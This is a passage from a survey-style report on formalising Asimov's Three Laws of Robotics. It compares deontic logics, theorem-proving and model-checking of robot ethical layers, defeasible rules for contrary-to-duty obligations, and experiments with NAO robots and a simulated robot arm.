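| Description logic | ¬O* ⊔ ∀r.¬act(R1, term) |

Description logics represent classes of things and the relations between them. In this translation the things are possible worlds, and each letter becomes the class of worlds where it is true. The relation r leads from a world to the worlds acceptable from it. ∀r.C is the class of worlds from which r leads only to members of C, which is what □ means. ⊔ is the union of two classes. The last row therefore describes the worlds in which either O* is not in force or R1 ends life support in none of the acceptable worlds.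 The translation is one-to-one, so it loses nothing SDL can express.

To find out whether O* guarantees the best outcome, Furbach and colleagues ask Hyper whether O* could be in force while some acceptable world lacks that outcome:

O* ∧ ◊¬(+!!)

Hyper finds that this is impossible, for a reason that is easy to follow:

1. Suppose that O* is in force at world a, and that the best outcome fails at some world b acceptable from a.
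2. By O*, R1 does not end life support in any world acceptable from a, and R2 does not delay the medication in any of them.
3. So neither action happens at b.
4. If neither action happens, the best outcome results. This contradicts the supposition about b.

Step 4 works because the formalisation requires the formulas about outcomes to hold in the acceptable worlds as well as the actual one. The other three codes fail the test, as they did in the original. Hyper needed about 0.05 seconds for the proof and 2.6 seconds including part of the translation, and another reasoner, Pellet, took about as long. Neither program needed human guidance. The same method can test whether a code contradicts itself, or whether a new rule adds anything to the existing ones. The second test adds the negation of the new rule to the code, and if this produces a contradiction, the code already implied the rule.

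But Hyper proved something slightly different from the original result. Furbach and colleagues describe the query as a test of whether the best outcome "will come to pass", but the proof shows only that the outcome holds in every acceptable world, meaning that it ought to come to pass. Bringsjord and colleagues also assumed that the robots do what they ought, a premise the SDL version omits. Without this premise, which would be easy to restore, the proof is compatible with R1 ending H1's life support in breach of the code.

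### Whether MADL differs from SDL

Furbach and colleagues justify using SDL by reporting a claim that MADL is "not essentially different" from it. The claim seems to come from Murakami (2004), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, where it is a criticism. Murakami argues that Horty's deontic operators are "normal", so the paradoxes of deontic logic return. An operator is normal, roughly, if it obeys SDL's rule for theorems and its axiom A2.

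A well-known example is Ross's paradox, which Murakami also discussed in 2007. Suppose that you ought to post a letter. "If you post it, you post it or burn it" is a tautology. The rule for theorems and A2 then imply that you ought to post the letter or burn it, which is an odd conclusion. The operator ⊙ allows the same inference.

The two logics therefore share some faults, but they are not interchangeable. Horty also describes the agent's ought as a normal modal operator, yet in the gambling example what the agent ought to do differs from what ought to be.

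The difference doesn't affect the four hospital queries, because the codes supply the obligations as premises and each robot has only one relevant action. It would matter in a slightly larger hospital. In MADL, if R2 ought to keep H1's life support running, it follows that R2 can. In SDL, nothing connects the letter act(R2, term) to R2's abilities, so the overseers could give R2 an impossible duty without the prover detecting it.

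SDL also blurs the difference between not doing something and preventing it. The SDL version has ¬act(R1, term), "R1 does not end life support", where the original has [R1] ¬term, "R1 sees to it that life support does not end". If R2 could also switch off the machine, R1 could satisfy its SDL duty by watching R2 do it, even though the law forbids allowing harm through inaction. One could write □¬term instead, but that doesn't assign the duty to maintain life support to any particular agent.

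### A robot that uses the Three Laws

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) implemented the Three Laws on a physical robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They chose the laws because they are well known and straightforward, but say they do not consider the laws a viable code of machine ethics. Their program has no operator for "ought" and uses the laws to rank the tasks the robot could do next.

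Earlier designs had an ethical layer that could veto the actions a robot's controller proposed. A veto is not enough for the First Law, because preventing harm may require an action that the controller never suggested. The ethical layer here can therefore propose tasks of its own. About once a second it goes through these steps:

1. The controller suggests tasks. In the experiments these are to walk to object A or to object B.
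2. A simulator predicts the paths of the robot and the human for each task. It measures how close each of them would come to danger and how close the robot would get to its objective.
3. If the human would come too close to danger under every suggested task, a planner adds three more. Each is a point on the human's predicted path where the robot could get in the way. The planner picks the earliest point that the robot can reach in time and two points further along.
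4. The simulator scores the new tasks in the same way.
5. A decision module compares all the tasks and selects the best.

A recorder logs the scores and the reasoning, so that people can reconstruct each decision afterwards.

The decision module compares two tasks by going down the following list until it finds a difference:

| Which task is better? | Source of the rule |
|---|---|
| The one that keeps the human further from danger | First Law |
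| The one that brings the robot closer to an objective that a human has ordered | Second Law |
| The one that keeps the robot further from danger | Third Law |
| The one with the shorter walk if the human is close to danger, or the longer wait at the interception point if not | Added by the authors |

For the rows that represent laws, the module counts two tasks as equal if both meet a set threshold. In most of the trials, the threshold for a human's distance from danger was 1.5 metres. Tasks that leave the human 2 and 3 metres away are then equal under the First Law, and the Second Law decides between them. If the tasks leave the human 0.8 and 1.2 metres away, the module prefers the one that leaves 1.2. Without thresholds, the robot would ignore any order if doing so kept a human one centimetre further from danger. The thresholds are therefore part of the ethics, and a higher one for the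 robot's own safety, for instance, makes it more inclined to protect itself.

The simulator relies on strong assumptions about people. The human always walks in a straight line towards some object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot. The simulator infers the human's goal by extending the line of travel and picking the nearest object. It assigns no goal to a human standing still, and the robot treats that person as safe. In Horty's theory, an agent compares its choices across everything that others might do, as in the columns of the overtaking table. The simulator predicts only one course of action for the human, so the robot's table has one column.

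### The physical trials

The team tested the system with two small humanoid NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One robot ran the ethical layer. The other stood in for the human and walked at half the speed. Object A was "dangerous" and object B was "safe".

| Trial | The "human" | The robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, without an order | Went to B |
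| Obedience | Stands still | A, by order | Went to A despite the danger |
| Saving the human | Walks towards A | B, without an order | Intercepted the human, then went to B |
| Saving the human and obeying | Walks towards A | A, by order | Intercepted the human first, then went to A |
| Saving the human with the added rules | Walks towards A | B, without an order | Intercepted the human nearer to A, then went to B |

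In the trial where the robot had to save the human without an order, the decision module compared five tasks, which were walking to object A, to object B or to one of three interception points. Walking to either object or waiting at the furthest interception point would have let the human come too close to danger. Of the two remaining points, the robot chose the one that kept it further from danger. The simulator had misjudged the walking times, so the robot reached the human from the side, but frequent replanning compensated for the error. With the added rules and a smaller danger zone, the robot chose a point where it could wait longer, and it arrived on the human's path in time.

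The robot behaved as the ranking of the laws requires in all five trials, but Bremner and colleagues describe only one demonstration for each setting, which they say is representative of several, and give no failure rate. The "human" was also programmed to stop when the robot came near, matching the assumption built into the simulator. The trials show that the parts work together in a very simple setting, but they provide little evidence of how reliably the robot would protect a person.

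### What the model checker verified

For a stronger guarantee, Bremner and colleagues used model checking, which explores every state that a model of a system can reach and tests whether a given property always holds. If the property fails, the model checker produces a counterexample. The team applied it only to the decision module, in the case where a human has given the robot an order.

They replaced the simulator with a program that supplies every possible combination of results. Under each law, the first task in a pair may be better than, worse than or equal to the second. The added rule always favours one of the two. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations for a pair of tasks, or 108 once we include whether the human is close to danger. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 2 × 54³ = 314,928 combinations.

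The checker verified one property for each law, here in words:

- **First Law.** If the module selects task 1, then either task 1 does not put the human in significant danger or task 2 would put the human in greater danger.
- **Second Law.** If it selects task 1 although task 2 would bring the robot closer to its ordered objective, then task 2 would put the human in more danger.
- **Third Law.** If it selects task 1 although task 2 would be safer for the robot, then task 2 would either put the human in more danger or leave the robot further from its ordered objective.

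| | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First Law property | 43 seconds | 64 hours |
| Second Law property | 48 seconds | 73 hours |
| Third Law property | 52 seconds | 76 hours |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

The check with three tasks succeeded only with extra assumptions. At first the program also supplied impossible results, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is best in such a circle, so the module selects nothing. The check quickly showed that the module might never select a task, and the team stopped its check of the three laws after a week. Once the team assumed that the comparisons are never circular, the checks succeeded, including the check that the module always selects a task. They defend the assumption with informal proofs from basic facts about objects in space. They also suggest a monitor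 that could detect when a working robot violates the assumptions behind its verification.

None of these assumptions requires the simulator to be accurate, so the result holds even when its predictions are wrong. Bremner and colleagues accept that no proof can guarantee correct behaviour in an unpredictable world. They aim to prove that the robot chooses correctly given the information it has.

The check also covered fewer tasks than the trials did. The authors argue that three tasks are enough because the planner generates three. But the module adds these to the two that the controller suggested, and in the trials it compared all five. Checking five tasks in the same way would involve ten pairs instead of three, and three already took days.

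A short general argument proves the three properties for any number of tasks. The module selects a task x only if x beats every other task y, and x beats y by being better in the first row of the list where they differ. Suppose that y would bring the robot closer to its ordered objective than x would. Then x cannot have beaten y on the Second Law row or any row below it, so it must have beaten y on the First Law row. This is the Second Law property, and the other two follow similarly. The argument uses variables for "every task", which is the kind of generality that the small-logic view was meant to avoid.

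The model checker is still useful because it can catch mistakes in a program that a proof about the written rules would miss. But it examined an automatic translation of the Python program rather than the program itself, and such translations can go wrong. In an earlier project by members of the same team, a hand-built model of a robot on a five-by-five grid gave very different probabilities from those in the experiments, which was one reason the team automated the translation.

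### Correct programs and correct rules

Two of the team, Dennis and Fisher (2024), later distinguished between checking that a program follows its ethical rules and checking that they are the right rules, in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They put the Asimov robot in the first category. The check showed that the robot would break a lower law only when every alternative broke a higher one, but not that this ranking matched the values of the people the robot affects.

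Even a small set of rules can be hard for those people to inspect and approve. Dennis and Fisher give an example from their own work, a smart home that did not evacuate people during a fire at night. The home followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers had given "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. People could leave only if they could see, so having the lights on was both a bad effect and a means of getting them out. The doctrine forbade this, so the home kept the lights off and people could not leave.

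The model had only two actions and a few possible consequences, but its designers still missed the problem. The researchers who wrote the original paper on the system couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the evacuation.

Small models make it practical to test the rules against particular cases, such as whether the home always evacuates in a fire. Dennis and Fisher describe a similar check for an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing. Under its rules, harm to people is worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The possible landing sites were an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. A model checker checked every combination of available sites and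 confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if it could not use the empty field.

### What a small logic gains and gives up

The main advantage is that checking is automatic and complete. Once a model is finite and small enough, the checker will reach an answer without human help, and engineers can rerun it whenever they change a rule. The prover for the deontic cognitive event calculus is not guaranteed to reach an answer. Small models can also include deontic notions. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith classify the actions in a model as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then apply model checking.

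A small logic leaves much of the First Law to other parts of the system. The checker verifies how the robot orders its options, while the simulator and the labels given to objects in advance determine what counts as harm. Bremner's robot uses distance from objects labelled dangerous instead of the First Law formula's predicate for injury. If a "safe" object turns out to be a hot stove, the robot may let a person walk into it, and all three verified properties will still be true. The scores also don't measure whether the robot itself might knock someone over.

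The list of people is fixed too. The robot tracks one human, and if two people are in danger and it can save only one, its scores do not determine which. A new visitor to the ward would require changes to the simulator and the scoring, and perhaps another check. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) also objects that systems of this kind evaluate only single actions or short plans. A robot that delivered pain medication slightly late every night might pass each check and still cause much suffering over a year.

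Bremner's robot also cannot reason about the laws, because they exist only as the order of comparisons in its program. For example, it cannot determine whether a proposed fourth law would be redundant. Furbach's version can answer such questions, but only about the actions on its list.

A robot may manage with a small logic while it works, but its designers still need the general law, in symbols or in English, to decide which duties belong on the finite list. The four duties at the start of this section came from the First Law formula and a judgement about what injures whom. If the hospital introduces a new drug, the four duties do not apply to it, but the general law does once someone establishes that the drug is harmful to a patient.

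## The view that the laws need exceptions more than quantifiers

Two of Asimov's three laws contain exceptions for conflicts with higher laws. Designers can replace "every robot" with a list of robots, as the small-logic view proposes, but even one robot with one patient will receive orders that it should refuse. It will also work with people who have broken their duties, and it may break one itself, so it needs rules for what to do after a duty is broken. On this view, designers therefore most urgently need a logic in which one rule can override another and breaking a duty can create a new one.

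Nobody seems to have proposed this view as a reply to footnote 11. Support for it comes mainly from research on legal reasoning, because statutes are full of exceptions and penalties.

### Strict priority and weighing

The plot of Asimov's *Runaround* (1942) depends on a conflict between the Second and Third Laws. Powell and Donovan, two engineers on Mercury, send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium they need for life support. Donovan words the order casually. The selenium pool is dangerous to robots, and Speedy's makers have strengthened its Third Law because the robot was expensive. Speedy runs in a circle around the pool without fetching the selenium or coming back.

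As worded, the laws give a clear answer. A robot must protect itself only so long as this does not conflict with an order, so Speedy ought to fetch the selenium whatever the danger. This is strict priority, under which a lower law matters only if the higher laws leave the question open. But Speedy weighs the laws against each other as if they were forces. Suppose that the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a strength of 2, and that the danger pushes it away with a strength of 6 divided by the distance in kilometres. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

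| Distance from the pool | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 2 | 1 | Speedy moves closer |
| 3 km | 2 | 2 | The forces balance |
| 2 km | 2 | 3 | Speedy backs away |

The forces balance everywhere on a circle 3 kilometres from the pool. When the engineers put oxalic acid in Speedy's path to increase the danger, the robot just moves to a new point of balance. In the example, raising the 6 to 8 would move the circle out to 4 kilometres. Powell breaks the deadlock by risking his own life in the heat, because the First Law then applies and outweighs everything else.

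Both ways of settling conflicts are easy to program. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them. They give each obligation a level and a weight. The solver minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level before it moves to the next one down, so an obligation on a higher level always takes priority. Within a level, breaking one obligation of weight 3 is as bad as breaking three of weight 1.

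Strict priority prevents Speedy's deadlock, but it also ranks an order to fetch coffee above the survival of a very expensive robot. Weighing the laws against each other avoids this but needs numbers that are hard to justify. It is also risky for the First Law, because enough minor conveniences could together outweigh an injury.

### Chisholm's paradox

Priorities do not determine what to do once someone has broken a duty. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic (SDL) fails in such cases. Bringsjord and colleagues give a surgical version of Chisholm's example, in which s is "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and t is "Jones tells the patient that he is going to perform it":

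1. It ought to be that Jones performs the surgery: Os
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to: O(s → t)
3. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to: ¬s → O¬t
4. He does not perform it: ¬s

All four sentences could be true together, and Bringsjord and colleagues are willing to bet that this has happened in some hospital. In SDL, however, they lead to a contradiction:

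- Axiom A2 turns sentence 2 into Os → Ot.
- With sentence 1, modus ponens gives Ot, so Jones ought to tell the patient.
- Sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t, so Jones ought not to tell the patient.
- By axiom A3, Ot implies ¬O¬t, which contradicts the previous line.

Bringsjord and colleagues list human wrongdoing first among three problems that threaten their own programme. Their proofs are meant to rule out wrongdoing by robots but not by the humans who work with them, and don't specify how a robot should respond when a human does wrong.

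The contradiction could also disable the safeguard that requires every action to have a proof of permissibility. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a prover that reasoned from these four sentences could prove any action permissible, including ending a patient's life support.

MADL has the same problem, because Horty's operator for what an agent ought to do obeys the same two axioms. Adding quantifiers would not help, since every step of the derivation would still be valid. This is the best argument for dealing with broken duties before adding quantifiers.

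One might blame the translation, because sentences 2 and 3 look alike in English but have O in different places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what happens if they are translated in the same way:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| O(s → t) | ¬s → O¬t | The four sentences contradict each other |
| O(s → t) | O(¬s → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| s → Ot | ¬s → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

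If O comes at the front of both, sentence 3 adds nothing, because Os already implies O(¬s → ¬t). Os also implies O(¬s → t), the opposite instruction. If O comes inside both, sentence 2 is true merely because Jones does not operate, whatever his duties are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, almost everyone now agrees that SDL cannot express a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is a duty like the one in sentence 3 that applies once someone has broken another duty.

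There is less agreement on how such duties work. Factual detachment is the rule that if p is true, and q ought to be the case if p is, then q ought to be the case. By this rule, Jones has a duty not to tell the patient. But the rule has an unwelcome result in James Forrester's case, where someone who kills his mother ought at least to kill her gently. If he is going to kill her, it follows that he has a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still spare her. Some logicians therefore apply the rule only when it is too late to change whether p is true. For a robot, this restriction would distinguish a patient it has already injured from one it is about to injure.

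### Defeasible deontic logic

A contrary-to-duty obligation is easy to mistake for an exception. Hatschka and colleagues illustrate the difference with three rules about a cottage: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. By the sea, a fence breaks no rule and can be any colour. Elsewhere, a white fence is better than a brown one, but it still should not be there. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) makes the same distinction. Similarly, a robot that injures someone and then fetches a doctor has responded correctly to the injury, but it has still broken the First Law.

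Defeasible deontic logic can represent both exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations. In the version by Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, a theory has three parts:

- **Facts** describe the situation, for example that a customer has sent an order.
- **Rules** state what normally follows. The rule Order ⇒O Pay means that someone who has sent an order is normally obliged to pay. An arrow with P introduces a permission instead.
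- **A superiority relation**, with the symbol >, specifies which of two conflicting rules is stronger.

The operator ⊗ means "failing that". Governatori and colleagues illustrate it with an Australian law of 2009 that forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 units. They write it as two rules, with r2 > r1:

- r1: ⇒O ¬CreditActivity ⊗ 2000CivilPenaltyUnits
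- r2: CreditLicence ⇒P CreditActivity

Rule r1 has no condition before the arrow, so it applies to everyone. People ought not to engage in credit activities, and those who do ought to pay the penalty. Rule r2 is an exception for people with a licence.

To prove that q is obligatory, one needs a rule for q whose conditions hold. Every rule for the opposite of q must also either have a condition that fails or lose to a stronger rule for q whose conditions hold. If a conflict remains, neither conclusion follows. For example, suppose one rule forbids vehicles in a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule is stronger, an ambulance has no duty either to enter or to stay out.

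Governatori and colleagues prove that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden if the superiority relation has no cycles and the facts do not already contain such a conflict. Computing all the conclusions takes time proportional to the size of the theory.

### The three laws as defeasible rules

The following encoding is this report's own and simplifies the laws considerably. It covers one robot and one possible action, and *do* means "the robot performs the action".

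| | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| L1a | ⇒O ¬injury ⊗ help | The robot ought not to injure a human and, failing that, ought to get help |
| L1b | harmful ⇒O ¬do | If the action would injure a human, the robot ought not to perform it |
| L2 | ordered ⇒O do | If a human has ordered the action, the robot ought to perform it |
| L3 | destructive ⇒O ¬do | If the action would destroy the robot, the robot ought not to perform it |

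The ranking is L1b > L2 and L2 > L3. The part of L1a about getting help reflects Asimov's clause on inaction, since leaving an injured person without help would allow further harm. The encoding omits the rest of that clause.

1. **Harmless order.** The facts are *ordered* and *¬injury*. L2 favours performing the action. L1b and L3 oppose it, but their conditions are not among the facts. The robot ought to obey.
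2. **Harmful order.** The facts are *ordered*, *harmful* and *¬injury*. L1b and L2 both apply, and L1b is stronger. The robot ought not to perform the action.
3. **Self-destructive order.** The facts are *ordered*, *destructive* and *¬injury*. L2 and L3 both apply, and L2 is stronger. The robot ought to obey, even though this will destroy it.
4. **Injury already done.** The only fact is *injury*. L1a yields the duty not to injure, which the robot has broken, so the next duty in the chain takes effect and the robot ought to get help.

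(The first three cases need *¬injury* as a fact because the formal definition treats a duty in a ⊗ chain as unmet unless the facts include its fulfilment. Without it, the robot would have to get help for an injury that nobody had suffered.)

The self-destructive order is Speedy's situation, and under the ranking the robot must go to the pool. Without L2 > L3, the robot has no duty to go and no duty to stay away. This is also a deadlock, but ranking the two rules can end it.

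In the injury case, the duty not to injure remains in force, but this causes no contradiction because a duty does not imply that anyone fulfils it. The surgeon's case works the same way. We can write its rules as ⇒O s, s ⇒O t and ¬s ⇒O ¬t, with ¬s as the only fact. The rule for t does not apply, so Jones ought to have operated and ought not to tell the patient that he is going to. One could argue that the duty to operate should itself trigger the duty to tell the patient, and write the middle rule as Os ⇒O t. The last two rules then conflict, and neither of their conclusions follows until someone ranks them.

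A drawback of using ⊗ for the First Law is that, according to Governatori and colleagues, someone who breaks the first duty in a chain but performs the next one has still complied with the rule, only to a lower degree. This makes sense for a customer who pays late but with interest, but it would be strange to say of a robot that crushed a patient's hand and then called a nurse. Splitting L1a into ⇒O ¬injury and O¬injury, injury ⇒O help keeps the robot's duties the same but makes the injury count as a violation.

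The encoding avoids quantifiers only because it covers a single robot and a single action, whereas the full exception in the Second Law refers to orders in general. The ranking also cannot settle conflicts within the First Law, such as when a robot can save only one of two people.

### A robot arm governed by defeasible rules

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, including Governatori, tested defeasible deontic logic on a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 centimetres wide, to the cell opposite its starting point. The centre cell is off-limits. Each type of agent makes 400 runs, covering 50 variations of each of eight tasks.

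The laws include an exception, a repair duty and a deliberate conflict:

- The cube must not be in the centre cell and, failing that, must leave it.
- When a sign turns yellow, the cube must first go to a yellow cell, which works like a checkpoint.
- If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre. This rule outranks the ban.
- If the cube has already been in the centre, the sign turns red. One rule then requires the cube to be in the centre while another forbids it, and neither is stronger. A further rule responds to this conflict by stopping the robot.

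A learned "world model" uses camera images and the position of the arm to predict the result of each possible push. The robot does not receive the cube's position directly, so small programs called probes estimate it, along with the colour of the sign, from the model's internal data. The planner considers sequences of up to three pushes, carries out the first push of the best sequence and then plans again.

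Three types of agent use the same planner but treat predicted violations differently. The "realistic" agent ignores the law. The "social" agent discards any push that it predicts will break the law. The "deviant" agent assigns a penalty to violations, so it breaks the law when this brings the cube enough closer to its goal. By default, the penalty for one violation equals half a cell's width of progress. The deviant agent therefore weighs the law against its goal, much as Speedy weighed an order against danger.

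| Agent | Reached the goal | Kept the whole cube out of the centre when required |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Deviant | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Social | 66.2% | 65.5% |

These obedience figures come from rescoring the ban on the centre cell alone. In the main results, the social agent obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. It reached the goal less often, largely because a violation could turn the sign red and stop it. The deviant agent's score depends on the penalty for a violation, and a higher penalty would probably have made the agent more obedient.

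Waldner and colleagues gave the social agent the cube's true position to find out why it still broke the law in a third of its runs. It then obeyed in 93% of runs, so most of the failures came from errors in perception and prediction. They call this problem the grounding gap. The average error was 3.1 centimetres, but in the worst 1% of pushes it was at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised obedience from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the agent also reached the goal more often.

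Mistakes about the facts also triggered the repair duty when nothing was wrong. The social agent concluded 129 times that it had to move the cube out of the centre cell, but in 68 of these cases the cube was not there. In a hospital, a robot with similar errors might repeatedly interrupt its work to get help for uninjured patients.

The other gap, which the authors call ontological, lies between the law and the planner. A ban on the centre cell could apply to the cube's midpoint or the whole cube, and to its entire path or only its final position. Rescoring the same runs under these readings changed the social agent's obedience from 65.5% to 97.8%. The logical rule stayed the same, so the engineer's choice of reading accounted for the whole difference.

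During each run of another experiment, the researchers introduced a new law requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. This withdrew any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 114 of these the repair duty had moved it to a legal cell by the next step. Updating the laws was therefore practical. Legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning a push took 12.5 seconds.

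The experiment supports the view that exceptions and repairs are useful even in a tiny world. One rule has a variable for cells, but with only nine cells, nine separate rules could replace it. The evidence is limited to a simulation in which the cube cannot rotate, and none of the laws is about harming people. Waldner and colleagues expect further problems on physical robots.

### Obligations as constraints

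*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) takes a rival approach. It represents "it ought to be that p" as a constraint that rejects any possible world in which p does not hold. If an event breaks the obligation, the program switches the constraint off.

They apply this to Chisholm's original example, in which Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he doesn't. The program accepts two worlds, one where Jones goes and tells them and one where he does neither. Because constraints can only reject worlds, not produce new conclusions, the program never derives contradictory duties.

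This solution is simple, and the programs can include variables and continuous time. But once Jones fails to go, the obligation to go no longer constrains anything. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) similarly lets a rule yield an obligation only if it is consistent with the facts. For robots, it seems better to keep the broken duty, as Governatori and colleagues do, since overseers will want to know when a robot has violated the First Law. A programmer using constraints can record the violation with a separate marker.

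People can also break the repair duty. In Gupta and colleagues' version of Forrester's example, the program allows no world in which Smith kills someone without doing so gently. If Jones stays at home but tells his neighbours that he is coming, the program finds no acceptable world. A robot would get no guidance in these cases unless the programmer had added another switch. With ⊗, the programmer can add a further duty to the chain.

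### Whether "unless" needs a special logic

A more serious challenge comes from research that handles exceptions in ordinary propositional logic. In 2022 Townsend and colleagues published a method that helps lawyers, ethicists and other experts write "social, legal, ethical, empathetic, and cultural" (SLEEC) rules for robots in English. In their main example, a nursing-home robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it should keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

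Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, show how to translate such rules. They read "p unless q" as ¬q → p. This leaves open what happens if q is true: "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" is compatible with her attending remotely from Rome. The phrase "in which case r" settles the matter by adding q → r. The rule about curtains then becomes three ordinary conditionals:

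| The user has asked and is … | The robot ought to … |
|---|---|
| dressed | open the curtains |
| undressed and not highly distressed | keep them closed and explain why |
| undressed and highly distressed | open them |

The exceptions are now part of the conditions, so no rule has to override another. The Second Law can be treated the same way. "Obey an order unless it is harmful, in which case refuse" becomes two conditionals, one for harmless orders and one for harmful ones. Troquard and colleagues accept that special deontic logics are valuable for more complex norms, but conclude that SLEEC rules do not need them.

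This shows that an exception clause alone does not require a non-classical logic. The translation also avoids Chisholm's paradox, because it represents each obligation by a plain letter, and the logic has no axioms about "ought" that could produce a contradiction. For the same reason, it cannot detect some conflicts. It represents "the robot ought to open the curtains" and "the robot ought not to open the curtains" by unrelated letters, so separate rules could make both true without producing a contradiction. Someone has to add a formula that prevents both from being true, or the experts must find the conflict beforehand.

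The translation also does not make reasoning easier in the worst case. Troquard and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of SLEEC rules implies an obligation is coNP-complete, so the time may grow exponentially with the number of rules. Defeasible deontic logic does not have this problem and is easier to revise, because adding an exception means adding a rule and a ranking, while the classical version requires changing the conditions of existing rules.

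Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, object to this reading of "unless" and recommend "if … then … else" instead. Their version of the curtain rule leaves out the duty to explain a refusal, but it has the robot open the curtains in the same situations as the "unless" version. They also argue that a logic with only true and false is too coarse for ethics, and assign degrees to conditions such as being dressed. In one example, a sock counts for 0.12 and a hat for 0.11. Their total is below the threshold of 0.8, so the robot treats the user as undressed. These degrees help to decide which condition holds, but the robot still either opens the curtains or doesn't.

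The classical and defeasible versions differ more when information is missing. Suppose someone orders a robot to open a valve, and the robot does not know whether this would hurt anyone. Under the classical version of the Second Law, the robot has a duty to obey only if it can establish that the action is harmless. Under L2, it has a duty to obey unless the facts include that the action is harmful, so it must open the valve. This default risks violating the First Law. Adding "the action is known to be safe" as a condition of L2 removes the default, but the robot would then have no duty to obey most orders until someone had checked that they were safe.

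## The view that the difficulty lies in the meaning of the words

On this view, the main obstacle to putting Asimov's laws into symbols is settling what their words mean. Any first-order logic can include the predicates Human and Injurious, but no logic determines what they apply to. A robot ordered to open a valve may lack a fact, such as whether anyone is standing near the pipe. But even if it knows exactly what will happen, it may be unable to tell whether the result counts as harm, for example if the noise will wake a patient or frighten an engineer.

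The rules of proof work the same way whatever a predicate means. If someone adds Injurious(surgery, H1) to a hospital robot's premises because a surgeon has to cut the patient open, the First Law formula yields ⊙R1 ¬surgery, so the robot ought to see to it that the operation does not take place. If the premise is ¬Injurious(surgery, H1) instead, no such duty follows. The reasoning is correct in both cases. A richer logic would not decide between the premises. Nor would a better treatment of exceptions, since the exception "unless the action is harmful" also depends on what counts as harm.

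### Clarke on vague words

The information technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read Asimov's stories as a thought experiment about whether rules could reliably control robots. Much of what goes wrong in the stories depends on what a word means. A robot needs a description to recognise human beings, and a designer could base it on skin colour, height or accent, which would leave anyone who didn't fit it unprotected. Artificial limbs and organs blur the line between humans and robots. "Harm" is even harder to define, because people can suffer psychologically as well as physically. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injuries, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth.

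Other failures would remain even if every word had an exact meaning. In "Robbie", a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. This is plainly the right choice, but the robot has to weigh a slight injury against a fatal one, and the First Law provides no way to compare harms. Clarke asks how a robot should compare a high probability of slight harm to one person with a low probability of serious harm to another.

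In another story, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk on a human's orders, and a second robot serves the milk to the victim. Neither robot knows it is helping to poison someone. A character in *The Naked Sun* complains that the First Law covers only what a robot does knowingly. A logic with an operator for knowledge, such as the deontic cognitive event calculus, could express that version of the law, so a richer logic does help in this case.

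Clarke also drafts extra laws to fill gaps. One forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the laws, and another forbids it to help build a robot that would not be subject to them. The additions make the code more complete but longer and more legalistic. From the stories as a whole, Clarke concludes that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules.

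This claim goes further than the evidence allows. Asimov said that the laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply new plots, so he looked for cases in which they fail. These cases show that the laws can fail, but they don't show how often they would, or that better laws would fail too. Clarke's practical advice is also less sweeping. Clarke says that real laws for robots would need "a much more formal approach", based in ethics as well as engineering, but expects the politics of drafting them to produce generalities too fuzzy to program.

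### Whether the laws are morally right

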